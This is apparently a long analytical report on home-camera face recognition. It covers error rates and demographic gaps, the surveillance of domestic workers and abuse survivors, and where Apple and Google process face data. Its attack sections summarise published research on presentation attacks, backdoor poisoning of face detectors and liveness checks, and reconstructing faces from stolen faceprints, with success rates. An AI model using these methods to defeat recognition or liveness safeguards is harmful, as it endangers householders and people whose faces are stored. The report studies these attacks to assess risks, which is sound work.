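Face recognition software has improved a great deal. In the talk *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*, NIST researcher Patrick Grother (2026) compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a score that fewer than one in 2 million pairs of different people would reach.

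The chance of a wrong match grows with the number of people in the library. If the library holds N people and the false match rate is f, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when that product is small. For a full Ring library of 50 profiles and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of misnaming a stranger is about 0.5%. A household that sees 20 strangers a day would get about 36 wrong names a year.

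| False match rate | Chance of misnaming one stranger | Wrong names a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.4 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 0.15% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 356 |

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Apple claims about 1 in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones, and NIST uses roughly 1 in 33,000 when it compares demographic groups.

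The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, and NIST warns that this is not true of some search software. The assumption is doubtful in homes too. Stored relatives look alike, so a stranger who resembles one brother probably resembles the other, and the wrong matches involve fewer visitors. The same strangers also come back. If the software mistakes a courier for the owner once, as in Frigate's example, it will probably do so again, so the 36 wrong matches might involve only three or four people.

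### Who gets the wrong name

False match rates differ far more between groups of people than missed match rates do. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches by comparing good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with the threshold set to give a false match rate of 0.00003 overall. Grother reports that an algorithm Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

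These gaps matter in a home because visitors often resemble the people who live there. Suppose a family has stored the faces of three teenage daughters. At a wrong-match rate of 1 in 200 for each stored face, the software would mistake about one in 67 of their visiting school friends for one of the daughters. For a Polish household with three sons in their twenties, the same software would misidentify about one friend in 5,300.

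Some algorithms have much smaller gaps between demographic groups than others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a separate test of searches through a large gallery, in which one algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. Part of that gap arose because the gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, but the false match rate per comparison was still roughly 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

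Developers can evidently narrow the gap. NIST attributes it to training data that lacks variety and to training that does not aim for equal rates. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. The worst-affected group therefore depends on the software, so the common summary that face recognition fails on dark-skinned women is too simple. A camera buyer would need results for the algorithm that the camera uses.

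### Why a doorstep is harder

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions under which face recognition should work, and gives the example of a head turned no more than 5 degrees sideways, up or down. A courier looking down at a parcel is outside that range. As a head turns further to the side, the software misses more true matches and accepts more false ones.

Very small faces can cause false matches too. In one of Grother's examples, an image of 32 by 24 pixels scored highly against a photograph of somebody else. That image has 768 pixels, just above Frigate's default minimum of 750 for face recognition.

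A doorbell also stays at one height and has to work in whatever light there is. According to NIST, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a badly placed camera captures very tall or short people at an angle. Both make missed matches more common, so a tall resident or a child may trigger an "unknown" alert more often than the rest of the family. NIST says poor images may widen or narrow the demographic gaps in false matches, depending on the algorithm.

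Still, the best software can recognize a face even in poor pictures. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first even for some pictures in deep shadow or full profile. The test covered only one person, though, and a doorbell's chip may run a much smaller network.

A wrong name in an alert usually does little harm unless somebody acts on it. When NIST published its first large demographic study in 2019, Grother pointed out that a missed match may only mean trying again, whereas a false match in a search can put an innocent person under scrutiny. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how wrong matches led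 staff to confront customers and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. It also reports at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. An owner who saves the face of a suspected parcel thief is using face recognition as Rite Aid did, on a smaller scale and with nobody trained to check the alerts.

### Photographs, screens and masks

In a presentation attack, the attacker deliberately tries to cause a false match. Grother notes that an attacker can find pictures of a person's face on social media or take one in public, while a usable fingerprint or iris image is much harder to get. A burglar may therefore need only a homeowner's social media photos to pass as that homeowner.

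Recognition software does not by itself tell a face from a picture of one. That is the job of a separate liveness check. Al-Mutawa and Eassa (2020), in *A Smart Home System based on Internet of Things*, sort these checks into four kinds:

- Motion checks look for movements such as blinking, or for the way a nose shifts against the cheeks when a real head turns.
- Texture checks look for traces of paper, ink or screen pixels.
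- Image quality checks look for the blur and colour changes that come from photographing a photograph.
- Hybrid checks combine these.

Their design for logging in to a smart home sensibly requires both a password and a live face, so a forged face alone is not enough. They did not test the design against attackers.

A stricter liveness check also locks out more residents. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) tested a liveness network called AENet on CelebA-Spoof, a laboratory collection of celebrity photographs and forged versions of them. AENet wrongly rejected 4% of the live faces. At that rate, a family that unlocks its door 16 times a day would have to try again about once every day and a half.

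Attackers can also tamper with the liveness check before it reaches the lock. Someone who can alter a network's training examples may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern that only the attacker knows. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, altered a tenth of the training data for two liveness networks. Clean versions classified about 93% of the CelebA-Spoof images correctly. The versions trained on the altered data were about as accurate with most of the patterns tested, but they accepted every forged face that carried the attacker's pattern.

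*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a version that is harder to notice. The attacker blends features of one chosen forged picture into training images of live faces. The altered images look normal and keep their correct labels, but the trained network accepts that one forgery as live. Its overall accuracy barely changes, so a manufacturer's usual tests would probably not reveal the backdoor.

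Both attacks require access to the training data, which a burglar would not normally have. They are more of a concern for a brand that buys its networks from a supplier several companies up the supply chain, as many of Meari's customers do. A liveness check also depends on the images coming through the camera's lens, but attackers who control the device may be able to feed images directly into the software.

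### Making a detector invent or miss a face

Every step after face detection depends on the box and landmarks that the detector supplies, so an attacker can also target the detector. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned RetinaFace, a widely used type of detector, in two ways. They trained it on WIDER-Face, a public set of photographs, and tested it on celebrity portraits. The attacker could alter some of the training data and then needed only to show the finished system a picture.

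In one version of the attack, the detector learned to treat a small patterned square as a face. With 5% of the training images poisoned, it did so about 96% of the time. Its precision on ordinary faces was 98.4%, compared with 98.2% for a clean detector of the same kind, so its performance on those faces would not have revealed the attack. In the other version, a pattern on a real face made the detector rotate the facial landmarks by 30 degrees, which spoils the alignment. This worked up to 99.6% of the time but almost always failed when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training images.

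Le Roux and colleagues then printed the patterns on white paper and held them up to a camera. The invented faces appeared reliably, while the shifted landmarks switched between correct and wrong positions. At a front door, a printed pattern could set off false alerts or fill a face library with nonexistent visitors. A second detector from another source should catch most of these errors, since it is unlikely to have the same backdoor. Simple checks also help, such as confirming that the eyes are above the nose.

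Whether such a trick could open a door depends on the later steps. The *Survivability* study combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five recognition networks into 20 complete systems. The attack needs an accomplice, who stores a face in the system while displaying the pattern. Anyone who later displays the same pattern may match the accomplice. The attack succeeds only if the detector finds the face, the liveness check accepts it and the faceprints match, so its success rate is the product of the three rates.

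| Poisoned part and pattern | Face found | Accepted as live | Matched the accomplice | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, small patch | 99.9% | 20.4% | 95.3% | 19.4% |
| Detector, faint pattern across the face | 98.9% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 74.8% |
| Liveness check, patterned glasses | 97.5% | 77.4% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Recognition network, small patch | 99.2% | 20.3% | 97.6% | 19.7% |

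The liveness check stopped about four fifths of the small patches, even though nobody had designed it for them. The faint pattern got past the check far more often, but it is hard to reproduce on a real face. The figures may also overstate the attacker's success. Even without any pattern, the clean systems accepted 5% of pairs of different people as matches, more than a thousand times the rate NIST uses for its demographic comparisons, so a stricter threshold might have stopped some of the matches.

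Le Roux and colleagues also tried the attack on ten volunteers, using a beige sticky note as the pattern and a system they had assembled themselves, not a commercial lock. Up to 70% of the attempts succeeded when the pictures came from the same day. Across different days this fell to about 20%, probably because the light had changed, as it constantly does at a front door. The attack makes more sense against an office or a shared entrance than against a home, because somebody whom a household trusts to store a face can usually open the door already. A variant that needed no accomplice mostly failed.

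Hiding from a camera requires less access, because the attacker can look for patterns that cause errors in a trained network without changing its training data. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches, and software that had easily detected them before no longer did. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, well within a doorbell camera's range. The experiment tested person detectors, not face detectors, but Frigate looks for a face only inside the outline of a person, so if it missed the person, it would not look for the face.

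Fooling face recognition is not a very practical way for bystanders to protect themselves. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that most privacy research on the subject alters digital photographs, which doesn't help against a doorbell camera that takes its own. Methods that work on a real face, such as printed masks or projected light, often need special equipment or a pattern made for one person. A courier would have to wear the pattern all day, and a burglar could cover their face with a scarf instead.

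### Rebuilding a face from a faceprint

In template inversion, an attacker who has stolen a faceprint searches for a picture that produces nearly the same numbers. Suppose the stolen faceprint is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the attacker's first picture gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), for a similarity score of 0.48. The attacker changes the picture repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise the score. A picture that gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.96 and would pass a threshold of 0.7.

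Changing pixels freely could produce an image that scores highly but looks like nobody, so many methods search only among pictures that a face generator can make. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) compares two such methods with an algebraic method and a network that turns a faceprint directly into a picture. A search can take many attempts for each face. The direct network needs a lot of training but then works almost instantly, which would suit a thief with a whole database of faceprints.

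The attacker does not always need to know how the recognition network works internally. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes an attack that searches for a face using only the system's outputs and builds each picture by mixing standard face patterns. The attacker in *LBFTI* (2026) has the stolen faceprint but no access to the network's design or settings.

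Earlier reconstructions often had smooth, generic eyes, noses and mouths. In *CLIP-FTI*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) add information about facial features from CLIP, a network that links pictures with words, before a generator draws the face. They report sharper features and more correct identifications than earlier attacks, across several recognition networks and datasets. *GMoE-FTI* (October 2026) divides reconstruction among several specialised networks. These experiments used research datasets, not faceprints taken from home cameras.

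Researchers usually score an attack by first fixing the false match rate. They might set the threshold so that the software wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people, then count how many reconstructed faces score above it. The result also depends on the comparison photograph. In 2018, Guangcan Mai and colleagues reconstructed faces from a public set of news photographs without knowing the recognition network's internals. At a false match rate of 0.1%, about 95% of the reconstructions matched the original photograph, but only 58% matched a different photograph of the same person. The lower figure is a better estimate of an attacker's chance of fooling a door camera, because the stored picture and the stolen faceprint may well come from different moments.

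Success rates from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. *From Measurement to Mitigation* sets the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, at a similarity of about 0.11, rather than fixing the false match rate. A reconstruction that scored 0.2 would count as a success there but fall well short of the 0.35 that *City Sentinel* uses, although the two networks may space faces differently.

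*LBFTI* also requires a reconstruction to pass on a recognition network that was not used to train the attack. This matters because switching networks after a leak does not help if the thief has already turned the faceprints into pictures, which the new network can measure like any others. The experiments also show that the finding in *Zellmer* that nobody could reverse-engineer Facebook's face signatures does not hold for faceprints in general.

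A thief trying to open a lock with a reconstructed face would still have to get it past a liveness check, but a face search engine would probably accept it as an ordinary photograph. Being identified this way may be the more likely danger for a courier whose unnamed profile leaked from a doorbell company, because a good enough match with a picture online could reveal the courier's name.

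## Domestic workers and others recorded by someone else's camera

A nanny may spend forty hours a week in front of her employer's cameras. Encryption does not protect her from her employer, who can watch the footage.

### Eighteen domestic workers in the UK

He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies, carers and cleaners. They recruited through Facebook groups and university mailing lists and gave each participant a £20 gift card. They used a screening survey to select people who regularly encountered smart cameras, speakers or similar devices with AI features both at work and in their own homes. Eleven of the 18 were women, ten were migrants and seven lived with their employers.

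The online interviews lasted 74 minutes on average. Because participants understood "AI" differently, the interviewers asked about functions, such as whether a camera could tell that a baby was crying. New ideas had stopped appearing by the 16th interview, and two more interviews confirmed this. Three researchers then sorted the transcripts using a shared list of 66 labels. Their agreement averaged about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though this doesn't measure whether the participants' accounts were accurate.

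All 18 worried about being watched on camera at work. One nanny said, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." Another, who lived with her employer, had cameras in her bedroom. The employer saw on camera that a colleague was using her phone, and the nanny then saw the colleague get slapped. Because of this, when the employer demanded the nanny's own phone, she handed it over at once.

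AI features also made live-in workers worry about being judged. They thought an employer might use the log of crying alerts to check how quickly they had responded, although He and colleagues quote nobody whose employer had done so. One nanny found a previous worker's name still stored on a smart speaker and wondered what the system would keep about her. Ring's face library can similarly keep a named profile long after the person has stopped coming to the house.

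Participants also described employment agencies as a threat, and said they sided with employers and gave no training on privacy. Contracts referred vaguely to "CCTV" without mentioning AI features or how long the employer would keep the data. Some migrants feared that refusing a heavily monitored job would cost them their visa or future placements. The evidence about agencies is more limited than the evidence about cameras, because the participant table lists only seven of the 18 participants as agency workers. A woman who complained about agency fees is not among the seven, though she may have used an agency earlier.

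Many participants also saw benefits. Footage could prove that they worked well or settle a dispute about what had happened to a child. One housekeeper felt "100% secure" working for a government official who had bodyguards and more than 20 cameras.

He and colleagues turn these accounts into a threat model, a description of what needs protecting, from whom, and how harm could happen. The things to protect include recordings, daily routines, reputation, job security and a say in the rules about monitoring. The adversaries are employers, agencies, relatives who control a household's devices, and the platforms that store the data. The harms include excessive monitoring, misread behaviour, retaliation and records kept after the job ends.

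The model also covers the workers' own homes, where many of them decide whom a camera records. After being monitored at work, one man put stickers on his front door to warn passers-by and limited face recognition on his devices. A nanny turned off face recognition on her own camera.

Interviews like these can show that something happens and how it affects people, but not how common it is. The researchers did not inspect devices or speak to employers, so when a nanny described a camera turning towards her as she held a crying baby, they could not tell whether it was following sound or movement, or whether a parent was steering it. The sample also left out workers with no smart devices of their own and those who could not do an interview in English, who may be the most isolated.

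### What nannies and parents assume about each other

Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025) did interview employers for *They Didn’t Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*. In 2019 they spoke to 25 American nannies, au pairs and babysitters, and to 16 parents, none of whom employed any of the 25 workers. *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same nanny interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

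Twenty-two of the 25 nannies had worked in a home with an indoor camera. Most wanted employers to tell them about cameras, but some were afraid to ask in case they seemed to have something to hide. Parents often took this silence to mean the nanny didn't mind. One parent installed a second camera without telling the nanny because she had accepted the first. But most parents said they would not have found a question about cameras suspicious, so some of this misunderstanding would be easy to fix.

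Some parents distinguished between checking on a child and monitoring the nanny, but the effect on the nanny was much the same. One nanny said her employers fired her after seeing her use her phone for about ten minutes while the child played. She believed the footage was an excuse for religious discrimination.

Most of the nannies worried far more about their employers than about camera companies. One was "perfectly fine" with security systems whose footage the family could not control, because parents could not use them to micromanage her. This view conflicts with the usual privacy advice that data is safest when only the household holds it.

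### Cameras used by an abusive partner

Partners can misuse the same access. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with three survivors of abuse and 17 people who support survivors, such as legal advocates. The participants described 39 cases involving connected devices. Hidden cameras came up in 13 interviews, and cameras the survivor knew about came up in 11. In four interviews, participants described an abuser who had left the home but could still watch through its cameras or doorbell.

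One survivor's partner claimed he could not access their Ring doorbell from his phone. The survivor found the phone listed as an authorised device in the settings. Amazon then said it could not unlink the doorbell without the partner's Ring password. At the time, Ring's log showed when somebody had watched live video but not who, and any user could delete the log. Participants also said that a restraining order could force an abuser out of the house without requiring the abuser to give up its cameras.

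Most of these accounts are second-hand, and the participants were mainly white women in the American Midwest. The advocates averaged nearly nine years' experience, so they can describe how abuse works, but they can't reliably say how many homes it affects.

### When the alert includes a name

In five of those interviews, abusers had tracked a survivor's movements through the logs or notifications of alarms, garage doors and motion-activated lights. One survivor turned off the alarm's notifications before leaving so that her partner would be slower to notice.

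Unlike a garage door log, which shows only that somebody came home, a face recognition alert can identify the person. An abuser who still controls a doorbell with Ring's Familiar Faces feature could receive a "New Face at Front Door" alert when a survivor's lawyer first visits. Once the abuser has named that face, the app can report each return visit. This is a prediction, since none of the types of abuse that Stephenson and colleagues list involves face recognition, but the abuser would only need to use the feature in the ordinary way.

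Alerts that identify a nanny by name can give her employer a record of when she arrives and leaves. If she works five days a week for 48 weeks, her arrivals and departures could produce 480 entries a year, which her employer can filter by name instead of watching the recordings. If the camera failed to recognise her a hypothetical 5% of the time, 12 of her 240 arrivals would be missing from the filtered list, and an employer who didn't check the full video might conclude that she had been late or absent.

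The nannies in the 2019 interviews minded doorbell cameras less than indoor ones, partly because they passed the doorbell cameras only when entering or leaving and assumed the cameras were there for security. Their attitudes depended heavily on a camera's purpose, so they might well object to a doorbell camera that recorded their hours.

### Notice, camera-free areas and covers

Workers and guests learn about cameras before they arrive only if the employer or host tells them or an agency puts the cameras in the contract. In a study by Abu-Salma and colleagues, most nannies considered disclosure the most important protection, and most parents agreed that they should disclose indoor cameras, though fewer had done so. One nanny felt more comfortable with a family that told her from the start that they checked the cameras regularly than with one whose habits she had to guess. The study offers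 evidence of what people want, but it did not test whether a particular form of notice changed anything.

Owners may not realise that they have duties to the people they record. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) calls such owners "amateur joint data controllers". *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) proposes that the app explain during account setup that a camera may record guests and domestic workers. That could help forgetful owners, but it would not give workers much power to refuse. Most of the American parents said they would be reluctant to hire a nanny who objected to being recorded.

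Whether workers have a camera-free area also depends on the employer. Some nannies wanted somewhere unwatched to take breaks, which few parents had considered. A UK carer persuaded an employer to move a camera from a bedroom to the living room, but other employers refused similar requests because of security concerns. These are individual experiences rather than results from a trial. In a room without a camera, workers don't have to trust software to protect their privacy, but they still have to pass the doorbell camera to get there.

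*BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) cites earlier work by Ahmad and colleagues that recommended lens caps because people can see whether the camera is covered. An indicator light gives less assurance because, as one nanny pointed out, parents could switch it off. However, a lens cap does not stop the microphone, and it can stay on only if the owner tolerates it. One parent said a nanny could cover the living room camera while she was there, but that wanting to do so "might have been a red flag". Neither interview study with domestic workers tested covers. Advocates warned that an abuser who notices a change may retaliate, so covering a camera in an abusive home could be dangerous.

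### Guest controls

Researchers have proposed a guest mode that would temporarily stop recording, switch off AI analysis or shorten how long the system keeps data. The manufacturer would have to build it and the owner would have to use it. The researchers want workers to be able to see whether the mode is on without opening an app, even if they cannot change the settings. They also propose deleting a worker's data automatically when the job ends. They did not build or test either idea.

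The study of Chinese apps suggests letting owners switch off data collection for particular groups, such as visitors. If the camera used face recognition to do this, it might have to measure visitors' faces in order to exclude them. A mode that stops collection from nine to five, or whenever the nanny is working, avoids this problem.

Deletion rights are harder to design for employees than for couriers because employees depend on the householder for their wages. Nannies and parents mostly agreed that letting a nanny delete footage would cause trouble. Some nannies preferred automatic limits on how long the system keeps footage, which would save them from having to ask for it to be deleted.

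For abusive relationships, Stephenson and colleagues propose giving control to everyone who lives in a home and removing it from anyone who has moved out. They also propose logs that name each user and can't be deleted by anyone. They acknowledge that assigning control this way may conflict with ownership law and that an abuser could use the logs for surveillance. They identified the need for these changes through interviews but did not test them.

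### Signals that refuse recognition

BLINDSPOT lets a bystander signal directly to the camera. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou built it on a smartphone, which detects each face, tracks it between frames and blurs it if the person asks. The phone does this before storing or sending the video, and it never makes a faceprint. It also checks that the signal came from near the right face, so one person cannot easily signal for another.

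| Signal | What the bystander needs | Range | Ease of use | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe across the face | Nothing | 3 metres | High | Low |
| Coded flashes from a small light | A cheap LED device | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Ultra-wideband radio, which gives distance and direction | An expensive tag | Long | Low | High |

A hand swipe takes effect in about 0.16 seconds, while the radio tag takes about two seconds. In two seconds, somebody walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.8 metres, which is most of the 3 to 4 metres at which Ring's sharper cameras can recognise a face. A doorbell using the tag would therefore have to wait for a possible refusal before computing any faceprint.

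The phone also discards its record of a face one second after it stops detecting it. A nanny who turned away for longer would probably have to swipe again, which would be burdensome over a working day. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which examines privacy around camera glasses, points out that glasses need protections suited to chance encounters. At home the same people return every week, so a preference saved once would be more practical. But linking that preference to a person's face would again require a faceprint. *Cardea* (2016), an earlier system in which a raised palm meant "do not photograph me", required people to register first so that a server could recognise them.

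In a preliminary user study of BLINDSPOT, participants strongly preferred the discretion of the radio tag. That result is weak evidence about workplaces where the employer controls the camera. The manufacturer would have to build in the feature, the employer would have to leave it on, and the worker would have to know about it and perhaps carry a tag. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) warns that people who do not signal may get no protection. The tag lets a nanny opt out discreetly, but her employer will still see a blurred face in the video, and a parent who distrusts a covered lens may distrust that too.

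## Face recognition kept inside the home

Guest modes, lens covers and opt-out signals all need the owner's cooperation. A manufacturer can move face recognition off its servers without the owner's help, and Apple and Google have done so to some degree. Ring matches faces in the cloud, but Apple matches them on a device in the owner's home, and Google's newer Nest cameras appear to match them on the camera.

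### Apple's home hub

Apple's system, HomeKit Secure Video, works with cameras that other companies make. It needs a home hub, such as an Apple TV or a HomePod speaker, to do the analysis. Apple's *HomeKit camera security* describes how the video travels. If a courier comes to the door, the steps are:

1. The camera detects motion and sends a clip straight to the hub over the home network, encrypted with a key that the two devices have agreed for that session.
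2. The hub decrypts the clip and checks whether it shows anything significant.
3. The hub compares the courier's face with the faces the household has stored and, if one matches, adds the name to the clip's details.
4. The hub encrypts the clip with a new random key and uploads it to iCloud, Apple's online storage. The key and the name go up separately, under end-to-end encryption.

When the owner opens the clip, their phone downloads and decrypts it. Apple stores the file but cannot view it. If the owner watches live while away from home, the hub passes on the encrypted stream without decrypting it.

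The names come from the owner's photo library and from the camera. People can tag their friends and relatives in the Photos app, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains that the owner can let the camera use those tags for only their own alerts, for the alerts of everyone in the home, or not at all. The Home app also lists recent visitors it could not identify, and the owner can tap one and add a name or a description, such as the guide's "Mom or Mail Carrier".

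Unlike Ring's system, Apple's can use the owner's photo library to name a friend who has never been to the house, if the owner has tagged them in a picture. The friend is unlikely to expect a doorbell to use that picture.

The household's face data includes names and pictures of faces. Apple's security guide does not mention faceprints, but it covers "all data used to classify a particular person's face", which would include them. The matching happens inside the home, but Apple stores this data in iCloud under end-to-end encryption. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* lists Home app data among the categories that always have this protection, with keys only on the user's trusted devices. Clips disappear after ten days, but the security guide gives no such limit for face data.

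### LG's cameras and Apple's cloud

In October 2026 Apple announced a doorbell and three cameras designed with the electronics company LG, due to go on sale from December. All four recognise familiar faces when the home has a hub. Owners set them up in Apple's app without an LG account, and Apple says neither company can read the data in the app.

The cameras also have built-in storage, so they keep recording when the Wi-Fi fails. A burglar therefore can't stop the recording by jamming the network, but some footage is stored, at least briefly, on a device that a thief can unscrew from the wall.

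End-to-end encryption protects data only between its two ends. The camera is one of those ends and handles the picture before it is encrypted, so the owner also has to trust the camera's software. *Apple Home Collection* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer John Gruber, who finds the choice of LG as a partner awkward because the company had just been caught selling televisions that listened to the room even in standby. The televisions' behavior is not evidence against the cameras, which nobody outside the two companies had been able to test when Gruber wrote.

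As a physical privacy feature, LG's indoor camera tilts up when somebody checks on the home and back down when the first member of the household returns. A lens that points at the floor is easier to trust than an indicator light. But because the camera tilts down when a household member comes home, it does little to protect a nanny whose employers are at work. Unless they have added her to the home in the app, the camera will presumably treat the house as empty while she is there.

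Apple has also started to run some camera analysis on its own servers. In iOS 27, its 2026 software, the Home app can describe a clip in words and search old footage. According to HomeKit News' *Apple Intelligence and 4K recording come to the Home app* (2026), some of this runs on the owner's iPhone or iPad and some in the cloud. Apple says that the cloud system, Private Cloud Compute, processes only the data a request needs, deletes it afterwards and never makes it accessible to the company, and that outside researchers can inspect the code.

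Apple has no key to stored clips, but when it analyses a clip in the cloud, a server has to work on readable data for a short time, so the protection depends on how Apple has built the server. Ring's TAKE encryption relies on a similar sealed area, although Ring holds the keys there for 24 hours. Apple's protection is easier to check than an ordinary privacy policy, but few owners could check it themselves.

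Many households will never use features such as video summaries, which Apple limits to one camera on its 2-terabyte storage plan, two on the 6-terabyte plan and five on the 12-terabyte plan. Apple does not describe moving face matching itself off the hub.

### From Google's servers to the Nest camera

Google's design has changed more than Apple's. Around 2019, Nest cameras detected faces themselves but matched them in the cloud. A spokesperson told CNET, in *With Apple HomeKit Secure Video*, that the camera sent encrypted data there for software to compare with the owner's library of familiar faces.

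Google's Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera, already ran one of its two face recognition features entirely on the device. That feature, Face Match, personalised the screen for whoever stood in front of it. The other, a security feature called Familiar Faces, relied partly on the cloud. A spokesperson told The Ambient, in *We took our privacy concerns to Google*, that the two shared some of the same technology. Face Match had an easier task, since it only had to recognise enrolled people who were looking at the screen. But both features ran on the same hardware, so hardware alone does not explain why Google used its servers for Familiar Faces.

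The current help page, Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, divides cameras into groups:

- Earlier Nest models, which owners set up in the Nest app, store face data in the cloud.
- Newer Nest models, which owners set up in the Google Home app, store it in the camera's internal memory.
- Walmart's onn cameras, which also work with Google's app, store it in the cloud.

The page describes where the data is stored, but not where the matching runs. A newer camera that keeps the library in its own memory presumably does the matching too. Two households can use the same app and feature but have their visitors' faces stored in different places, and the visitor to the home with the Walmart camera gets weaker protection.

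Google says that even for the newer cameras, "the cloud is used for cleanup", but that the cloud does not store face data. It doesn't explain what cleanup means, and the sentence does not appear in *Familiar face detection*, the version of the page for its previous subscription, Nest Aware. According to 9to5Google, Google began updating face libraries automatically to keep the best examples of each person, and in December 2025 it also started filtering out blurred and incomplete shots. Cleanup may refer to these changes. If servers do this sorting, they still receive pictures or faceprints from the newer cameras.

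Google also does not explain how Nest cameras in the same home share face data. They all use one face library, so a new camera recognises people the others have already learned to recognise. If each camera keeps the library in its own memory, the data has to be sent between them. Eufy's doorbell once used a cloud server for this, despite the company's promise of local storage.

Google gives household members more control over stored faces than Ring, which lets only the account's owner manage them. Everyone in the home can open the library in the app, except children under 13 in the United States. Deleting a profile removes the person and the snapshots the camera used to recognise them, but only in that home. According to Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*, the library may also disappear when the subscription expires or when the owner turns the feature off on every camera, whereas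 Ring can keep profiles for 180 days after that. Google's help page gives no time limit for keeping unnamed faces, and the lack of a limit is one of the complaints in the Nest lawsuits.

### What a legal demand could obtain

| | Apple, with a home hub | Newer Nest cameras | Older Nest cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where face detection runs | Home hub | Camera | Camera |
| Where matching runs | Home hub | Probably the camera | Google's servers |
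| Where faceprints rest | iCloud, end-to-end encrypted | The camera's memory, encrypted | Google's cloud, encrypted |
| Who holds the keys | The user's trusted devices | Google does not say | Google does not say |
| What a demand to the company could obtain | Clips and face data that Apple cannot decrypt; ordinary iCloud photos | Video in Google's cloud; probably not the face library | Video in Google's cloud; probably the face library too |

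The last row is inferred from how the systems work, since none of these documents covers legal demands for face data. Google says it encrypts face data from older Nest cameras and that the data "is not accessed by Google", but this doesn't mean Google is unable to access it. A company that matches faces on its servers must be able to use the faceprints there, and a court could probably order it to hand them over.

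Newer Nest cameras keep faceprints on the device, so police would have trouble getting the face library from Google. But Google stores Nest video in its cloud and doesn't claim to encrypt it end to end, so police could obtain the video with a warrant and run their own face recognition on it. Keeping faceprints on the camera therefore protects people much less when video of their faces is in the cloud. The main advantage of Apple's design is that it encrypts both the faceprints and the video.

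Apple's protection is weaker for the photo library. Apple holds the keys to iCloud photos by default, and they are end-to-end encrypted only if the user turns on Advanced Data Protection. Police could therefore demand the holiday photo from which the doorbell learned a friend's face, but not the video of the friend's visit.

A clip can also lose the stronger protection when its owner saves it. The camera maker Eve advertises that one tap saves a decrypted recording to the phone's camera roll. If the phone then backs up its photos to iCloud under the default settings, Apple holds the keys to that copy. An owner who saves a clip of a suspicious visitor for safekeeping may not realize that this changes who can view it.

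Keeping face recognition inside the home does not protect anyone from a demand made to the householder, who can open all the stored data. Police who know which house to approach can often just ask the householder for it.

### What local processing prevents, and what it leaves

Moving face recognition into the home and using end-to-end encryption would have prevented much of the harm in the earlier cases. The Ring employee who spied on female customers and colleagues could not have opened the files. Strangers who collected picture links from Meari's server would have downloaded only encrypted data. An intruder would have to attack homes one at a time, whereas a single break-in at a cloud company can expose all its customers.

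Keeping face recognition inside the home also makes a search across many households harder. Ring could build one because its servers hold usable faceprints from every account. Apple would first have to send each hub an update that made it run the search or upload its data. Apple controls the updates, so it could do this, but the change would be much more visible than writing a new program for its own servers. Owners still have to trust future updates as well as the current software.

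Account security matters more in this arrangement because anyone who logs in as the owner has the same access as the owner. Apple requires two-factor authentication for end-to-end encrypted data. Few Ring customers used it while it was optional. However, an owner who loses every trusted device and has no recovery method also loses the data, because Apple has no key to restore it.

This design does not protect the video if the hub or camera is hacked. The hub has to decrypt the video to analyse it, so an attacker who controls the hub can see it, and one who controls the camera does not need to break the encryption. Google says that nobody can reach or remove the internal memory of its newer cameras, which should at least make it hard to read the face library from a stolen doorbell.

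Local processing changes very little for the courier at the moment of delivery. The camera or hub measures the courier's face without the courier's permission, and the owner decides afterwards whether to save it. Google tells owners to get permission where the law requires it, "before you save their face data". By then the app has already shown the owner a picture of the courier and asked whether they know this person. Like Apple, Google suggests "mail carrier" as a name for a profile, so both companies expect owners to save the faces of people who came only to do a job.

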